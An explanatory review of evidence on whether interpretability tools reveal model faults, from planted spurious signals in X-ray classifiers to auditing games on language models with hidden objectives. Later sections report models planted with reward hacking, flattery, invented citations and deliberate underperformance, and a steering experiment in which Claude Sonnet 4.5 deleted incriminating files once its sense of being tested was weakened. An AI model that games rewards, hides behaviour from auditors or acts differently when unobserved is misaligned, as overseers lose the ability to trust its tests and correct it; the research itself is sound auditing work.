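The researchers trained networks to judge a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grade knee arthritis, and recognise ten dog breeds. They added a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

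The researchers then checked that each model had learned the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the affected class, and added the signal to them. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigns to the affected class. If adding the signal moves 180 of 200 images into that class, the score is 0.9. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score detects faults very well, but only someone who already knows which signal to add can compute it.

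Adebayo and colleagues tested four feature attribution methods. The gradient measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and discards negative signals on the way. To compare the resulting heat maps, the researchers used an index of visual similarity on which two unrelated images score close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Three measures use this index:

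- Known-signal detection compares the faulty model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the faulty and the normal model's maps of ordinary images, which lack the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the faulty model's maps would alert the engineer.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps of images that contain the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model looks as suspicious as the faulty one.

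The table gives the average values for the hand X-rays.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
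| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they failed to highlight the blur even when it was present. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best, but its maps also differed least between the faulty and the normal model. Earlier research found that methods of this type can be insensitive to a network's later layers, which would explain both results.

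The maps also highlighted tags that a model ignored, so an engineer who trusted such a map would reject a sound model. The similarity between the normal model's maps of tagged images and the ideal map of the tag was 0.46 to 0.61 for the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dogs.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret, and alone they do not establish the conclusion Adebayo and colleagues draw from them, that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. By the paper's own scale, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps, so the faulty model's maps did look different. The difference would still be of little use to the engineer, who has no normal model for comparison, and two sound networks trained from different random seeds might differ as much.

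### Concepts and training examples

The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept-based method that needs a person to supply example images of each concept. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist. TCAV revealed the model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when someone tested for them specifically, but it worked poorly for the blur even when someone tested for it. When the researchers tested only the six ordinary regions, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty model from the normal one. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

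Another method, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much removing each one would change the model's error on a given case. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty model's top-ranked images included more tagged ones, so an engineer who thought to examine a tagged X-ray could have noticed the pattern. A common check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the case. This share rose when the model was faulty, so the check would have reassured her.

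Software can also propose concepts. ACE cuts images into segments and uses them as candidate concepts, so the engineer might not need to think of the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues tested it, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people judge a model

To test how people use such explanations, the researchers asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

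| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, no group conclusively rejected the faulty models. Explanations did lower the median rating of a faulty model from 4 to 3, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a 3. Among people who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty models. The warning did not help people who saw no explanation or those who saw SmoothGrad, although SmoothGrad's maps do highlight a visible tag.

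The experiment tested only image classifiers, using explanation methods from 2018 or earlier, and a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning. But the planted faults were extreme, since each faulty model changed its answer in more than 85% of cases when the signal appeared. A model that relies on a signal only occasionally should be harder to catch.

### Mistakes in a readable model

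A doctor or a house buyer is more likely to decide whether to accept one prediction than to audit a whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied such decisions in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 laypeople in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a weighted sum, an inherently interpretable model. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the predictions were the same in all conditions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

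People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so by the usual test of simulatability it was the most interpretable version. But they did not follow the model more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so it set far too high a price on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who saw the weights could have worked out why. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than people who had one.

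The later experiments suggest that participants missed the model's mistakes because their attention was elsewhere. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the additional detail had distracted them from the apartment itself. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who can predict what a model will do may therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong, and an interface may have to draw attention to unusual cases as well as show how the model works.

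### Clinicians with a biased model

Laypeople may miss faults that an expert would see. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some cases without a model, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps of the chest X-rays.

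| Condition | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the clinicians' lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which is compatible with slight harm or with recovery of more than half of the loss, but not with full recovery.

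One biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, recall that bones lose density with age, and infer that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Clinicians have the medical knowledge this requires, but because the map shows only where the model responds, they have to work out for themselves which feature it is responding to.

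### Newer experiments on noticing bias

Even accurate information can make a fault harder to see. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everybody else will pass. Its accuracy is high, at 93.7%, but below the 94.8% achieved by predicting a pass for everyone. Each of the 83 participants saw eight predictions. One group received only the candidate's profile, the decision and a note on the model's origin. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it showed which inputs the model used.

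People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and their mistakes more often came from following the model. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the others. Nobody worked out the rule completely. The displays deliberately left out feature attributions, so the experiment shows the danger of irrelevant detail, not a failure of attribution methods.

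An experiment that did include attributions had a more encouraging result. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 non-experts different displays of loan decisions, including some produced with SHAP and LIME. When displays gave explicit values for each input's effect, people understood biased models better, noticed the bias more often and trusted the models less, as the argument for interpretability predicts. The conditions were favourable, however, because the models used named inputs that most readers could recognise as discriminatory, and the questionnaire asked outright whether the model included such factors. One change of design improved bias detection by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Trust also rose when the researchers altered a display so that the same bias was less noticeable.

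Explanations can fail to reveal faults because people don't always read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that they had not. Reading a bad explanation may be worse than reading none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 people in which uninformative explanations left participants less able to predict an image classifier's decisions than those who received no explanation.

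Studies of doctors using sound models have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which a model's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with a model alone to 82.7%. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Better average accuracy is a benefit, but it does not show that doctors would notice a fault in the model. The newer studies that found a benefit do not contradict the blind result of Adebayo and colleagues, because they either asked people directly about bias or used models without a planted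 fault.

### What attribution scores cannot show

A careful reader with plenty of time might still fail, because the explanation may not contain the information she needs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods in this class have two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data:

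Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here Φⱼ is the score of feature j, x is the case, and X is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's function whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features.

Suppose a model computes a credit rating from an applicant's debt alone, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 with an average of 0, and the baseline spreads applicants evenly over this range. More debt raises the rating if the model is f(x) = x and lowers it if the model is f(x) = −x. Both models give an applicant with average debt (x = 0) a rating of 0, which is also their average rating over the baseline. Since debt is the only feature, completeness fixes its score at her rating minus the average, 0 − 0 = 0, under both models. She cannot tell from this score whether to borrow more or less to raise her rating. A model that ignores debt and always outputs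 0 would also give the same score.

The reverse happens with a model that equals x up to 0.2 and then falls by 5.25 for every further unit of debt. Its average over the baseline is −1, so her score is 1, even though this model is identical to the first one for any debt near hers. The score depends on how the model treats people whose debt is far from hers, but she is asking about small changes to her own debt. The model's slope at x = 0 would answer that question correctly for all of these models, if the change is small enough.

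The theorem makes two assumptions. There must be a range of values around the case in which the question makes sense, with some of the baseline lying outside it. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy. Then, for any two behaviours near the case, the class contains two models that show these behaviours and receive the same score. Consider any rule for deciding between the behaviours from the scores alone. If its sensitivity is the lowest probability of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and its specificity the same for the other, then

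specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves 1, so without further knowledge of the model, a user cannot infer that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, or that a feature with a score of zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, treating eligibility criteria with scores near zero as having no effect on survival.

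This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, while someone looking at a heat map for a tag is interested in a whole region.

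In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. For tabular data, they prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients and counterfactual explanations (which give the nearest input with a different outcome) are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. These methods become informative once the user knows that the model is suitably simple, for instance that the tree has limited depth or that the function changes slowly. An organisation could therefore make its explanations more useful by publishing such a guarantee with them.

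Correlated features also cause trouble. If a patient's weight and waist measurement carry almost the same information, one model may rely on weight and an equally accurate one on waist, so a faithful ranking of features can change when the developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. Averaging over many models restores stability but leaves weight and waist tied. For someone checking the one model a hospital will use, faithfulness matters more than stability. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of features together. It proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when one group of features is correlated.

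Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the feature many times and observing the output. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. This takes little compute, but somebody has to suspect the watermark before the method can test for it.

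### Explanations that fail on new data

An explanation, like a model, can fail when conditions differ from those in the training data. Researchers often study a network by simplifying it and describing the simplified version. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified version still matches the original on unfamiliar inputs.

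The researchers trained small language models on strings of brackets, such as ([]{}), in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does with a mechanism called attention. They simplified the numbers that control attention by reducing them to a few dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of their variation as possible on a sample of training strings.

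With as few as four dimensions, the stand-in made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the stand-in's predictions often differed. Someone who relied on the stand-in would have expected failures that did not happen. Another stand-in, simplified to attend to exactly one earlier bracket, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, so it would have made the model look safer than it was.

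Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java functions and tested on other programming languages. The gap tended to be larger when the prediction required a precise rule, as with matching brackets, than when the nearby context gave many clues to the answer. These models were still small, and the size of the gap in large models is an open question. Agreement between an explanation and a model is therefore a test result, valid only for inputs like those tested. LIME has the same limit by design, since it imitates a model only near one input.

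### Better methods and better-trained users

Defenders of interpretability can reply that this evidence concerns particular methods used by people who were not trained in them. The point about methods has some merit. Bilodeau's theorem covers complete and linear attributions, and does not apply to TCAV or to models that people can read directly. Newer methods also try to reveal faults that the engineer does not already suspect. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the audio segments that best explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to find recurring descriptions. A person then reviews a short list of concepts instead of hundreds of clips. The list might include a steady background hum that no one had thought to look for.

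For text, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that screens candidate cues by looking at examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. In an invented example, a classifier calls 10% of negative film reviews positive, but 30% of the negative reviews that mention a certain director. The difference suggests that the name itself makes the classifier more likely to answer "positive", and the method then tests this with altered texts. Both approaches can find only what their components can express, so they would miss a blur that no captioning model mentions or a cue that never becomes a candidate, just as TCAV missed the blur.

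Training users would help with some of the failures. The apartment experiments show that people correct more mistakes when something directs their attention to the odd case, and an auditor could learn to look for such cases routinely. She could also learn to request heat maps for images that contain a suspected tag, as Adebayo and colleagues advise, and to distrust a display that omits inputs the model uses. But training cannot help her find information that a SHAP score does not contain. Medical training does not seem to be enough either, since Jabbour's clinicians were professionals working on a familiar task. They lacked practice in questioning a model, and it is unknown whether such practice would have helped them. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced auditors current methods and a model with a fault that the auditors do not know about. Some researchers have begun to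 run this experiment on language models, with both human and automated auditors.

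## Tests on large language models

An auditor can do more with a large language model than with an X-ray classifier. She can question it, reword a prompt and run it again 30 times, or read and alter the numbers inside it. She also has more to check, because the language model's objective leaves out more and its conditions of use vary more.

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has little to do with whether the model is honest or useful. Developers then train the model further on scores from human raters or automatic graders. These scores are proxies, and a model can raise them by flattering a rater or exploiting a fault in a grader. Once the model is deployed, users may ask it for a poem, a diagnosis or a week's programming,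 so no set of test prompts can represent everything they will ask.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. It is usually a logistic regression, like the model chosen for the pneumonia project. Fitting a probe takes labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless, and very little computation. A probe may have thousands of weights, and a reader can't interpret them individually, so it can show that the activations contain some piece of information without giving a readable account of it.

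A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has a long list of units, each with its own direction dᵢ, and from a few of them it builds an approximation ĥ of the activations h:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

Here zᵢ is the strength of unit i, which is zero for most units on any given token, and c is a constant. A common form of training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ × number of active units

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), the constant is zero, and the autoencoder has units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two units could together rebuild the activations with strengths 3 and 4, but the third can do so alone with strength 5, which incurs a smaller penalty. Researchers hope that directions found this way match concepts the model uses. They name a unit by reading the texts that activate it most, or have another language model do so.

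A probe can also use these units as its inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, select the units whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, and fit a logistic regression to only those units. The resulting probe might be a weighted sum of eight named concepts, which a person could read and edit much as the pneumonia team could edit the weight for asthma.

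### Readable classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts might also cope better with new conditions, because it should have fewer ways to pick up a spurious signal than a probe that can draw on every activation. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on the practical problem of detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose.

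Probes were trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model, with 4,046 prompts. A further 3,850 prompts came from other data sets and included unfamiliar tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Some were harmful but looked innocent, while others only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the main words in an alarming text.

The plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder unit could not fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 units did well on held-out prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

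Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ instead of the originals, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on held-out prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested the autoencoder only on familiar data would have missed most of this loss.

The units did help people find faults in the data. One of the best units for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that some harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The readable units therefore contributed to the plain probe's success, since the probe would presumably have learned the same artefacts from uncleaned data.

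The question-mark unit also suggests why a readable classifier may not be robust. Limiting a probe to a few units favours whatever a few units can express, and a question mark is easier to express than harmful intent. Smith and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations, along with the possibilities that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts and that the autoencoder failed to learn the right ones.

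Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar result on 113 classification tasks, which ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes helps a hypothetical researcher who already has five ordinary kinds of probe. For each task, the researcher picks the probe that does best on validation data and only then sees its score on the test data, so she can't choose an autoencoder probe because it happened to get lucky on the test.

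With plentiful data, a researcher who could choose autoencoder probes as well as other methods would pick one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average score would fall slightly. Autoencoder probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. Randomly wrong labels make the validation data unreliable too, so for that case Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. On eight tasks with changed inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, logistic regression generally did better.

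Editing the readable probes helped in some cases. In a task to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, one selected unit responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank eight units by relevance and then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for another task. But the ranking relied on information about how the inputs would change, which developers often lack. Simpler methods, such as examining the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest, also matched the autoencoders at finding faults in data sets.

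### Searching for a planted behaviour

Auditing games test whether people can discover what is wrong with a model, which classifying prompts does not require. They resemble the planted-defect tests on image models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective and asked them to identify the objective. It was reward hacking, or raising the training score in ways the developers did not intend. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. They also cite a different game in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

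The result shows that skilled people can find such a fault, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. If all teams were equally likely to succeed, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. People also cannot repeat the same audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it many more models to examine.

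Their benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours and does not readily disclose it when asked. The behaviours include always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor can talk to the model and may have one additional tool. It ends with ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on every model with every tool.

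| What the auditor could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and plain-text continuations from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Conversation and simulated user messages from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Conversation and answers with many varied forced beginnings | 51.6% |
| Conversation and summaries from an automated test program, Petri | 30.9% |
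| Conversation and an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, which do not look inside the model, a helper model writes varied inputs, runs the audited model on them and gives the auditor the results. When the auditor had to write the inputs for the same techniques itself, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with conversation alone. Most of the gain therefore came from the helper's work.

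Tools that read or alter internal activity helped with some models and not others. The researchers had planted each behaviour in some models by training them on documents that describe it, and in others by training them on example conversations. Within each set, some models resisted questioning more strongly than others. The next table compares the average result for five internal tools with the result for conversation alone.

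| Training material | Resistance to questioning | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

In the last group, the auditor did worse with nine of the 12 tools, which were of all kinds, than with conversation alone, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 points. A researcher who tested internal tools on only the easiest group would have concluded that they work. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group most resembles the models that developers will need to audit in future.

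Some individual gains were large, though the averages don't show this. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when someone asked about specific legislation. In one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone. It found it in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to units for AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With the varied forced beginnings, which required no access to the model's internals, it found the behaviour in 15.

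A tool could also provide the right evidence, but the auditor might not understand it. One model wrote programs that produced the expected answers to known test cases without solving the problem. The autoencoder flagged a unit for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the fault. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault. The clinicians who saw a heat map highlight low bone density faced a similar difficulty. In other runs, the auditor ignored its tool or followed a false lead. The honesty adjustment often produced confessions to faults the models did not have.

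A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, but the benchmark is lenient in other ways. The auditor starts from the premise that there is a behaviour to find, whereas the hospital engineer does not know whether the model is sound. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates also do not measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a sound model, which it could easily do with ten guesses.

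### Predicting how a model will respond to a changed prompt

Planted behaviours have a known cause, which makes scoring easy, but they may not resemble the faults that arise in ordinary training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study behaviour that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mainly from real conversations, and has another model look for unexpected responses. An investigating model then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

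In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number lies between 0 and 1, and "floor" rounds down. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave 2 to 9. When the investigator changed only the names of the two inputs, to a and b, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min", which were a spurious signal, instead of working through the arithmetic.

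Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because the investigator's explanation may be partly wrong. They turn these outcomes into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They discard claims about edits with changes in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the gap between the cutoffs makes mislabelling by chance less likely. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator thought each edit promising enough to try.

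Further checks removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect did not reappear in a second run, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained. A predicting model then read the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. This is a simulation test with a computer as the reader. In some runs, the predictor could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words. The table shows the AUC for three predictors.

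| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly worsened Gemini's predictions. The results for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, were similar. The researchers also varied the number of consultations and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night revising the instructions for each tool, but neither helped.

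All three tools had worked in earlier auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Planting a behaviour by narrow training often leaves something in the activations that would not normally be there. If a model keeps a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The randomNum case has no such anomaly. The names "max" and "min" are in the prompt and the wrong range is in the answer, so a predictor can read both without a tool, but it does not know that the names caused the wrong range.

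The tools almost never supplied that knowledge. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. It gave weaker hints for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to a prediction based on the conversation improved the AUC by only 0.001. The autoencoder's descriptions also made Opus more likely to conclude that an edit would make no difference. This lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, so the effects roughly cancelled.

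In one misleading case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function. Changing that default removed the behaviour, so Gemma had copied the name from there. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder described activity about listing famous streamers. After reading the descriptions, Opus lowered its probability for the correct claim to 32%, from 56% based on the conversation alone. The descriptions may have been accurate about what was active in the model and still suggested the wrong cause.

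A developer who wants to know what an edit does can run it, and a complete CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting an edit's effect is a stand-in for harder questions that no edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. To keep the test meaningful, they had to bar the predictor from changing the prompt or the activations, so their result does not cover methods that intervene inside a model. Some of the claims may also be impossible to predict without running the edit.

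Defenders of these tools often value them for suggesting hypotheses that people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They described each behaviour to two older versions of Claude Opus without naming the cause. For every case and both versions, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the answers, which may have influenced how they worded the descriptions. Even so, the results suggest that it is often easier to think of possible causes than to find ways of choosing between them.

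Asking the model about itself did not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own responses. Both improved considerably, including on kinds of prompt absent from their training, but neither clearly outperformed Opus, which made its predictions by reading the conversation. In a further experiment, a different model trained on the same data predicted the responses just as well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. Models trained to explain their behaviour freely produced explanations that helped weak readers to predict the model but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

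### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often detect that a situation is artificial. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its good results may not carry over to ordinary use. The tumour classifier that relied on the scanner's tag had a similar problem, but here the misleading signal is the test itself.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), which reports the company's safety tests, contains the best-known attempt to measure this effect by examining a model's internals. One set of 100 prompts places the model in fictional workplaces where it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 never took the misaligned action, but in more than 80% of its responses it said that the scenario looked like a test.

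The researchers then tried to weaken the model's internal signal of being tested. For one version of the signal, they recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The difference is a direction v. They changed the activations at every token to

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. They made four directions from pairs of prompts and took ten more from sparse autoencoder units, such as one for fake or suspicious content. That unit had become more active on the test scenarios in the course of training.

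Weakening any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Weakening some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8% or 9%, though most directions produced rates between 1% and 5% or no misaligned actions. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files. With a direction for "testing" weakened, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that it may have recognised one without saying so.

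The 8% figure is the highest result among 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the intervention to get a visible effect, so it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. The sample is also small. Eight misaligned responses out of 100 are compatible with a rate between about 3.5% and 15%, and none out of 100 with a rate of up to about 3%.

The intervention may also have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. To check whether any large disturbance might make the model behave badly, the researchers weakened ten random autoencoder units by the same amount, and this produced no misaligned actions. But a direction could combine awareness of tests with a tendency to act ethically, and subtracting it would then weaken both. This is less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour, but Anthropic cannot rule it out.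 Anthropic also notes that the model deleted the files without its usual reasoning about whether to do so, so the change may have made it think less carefully.

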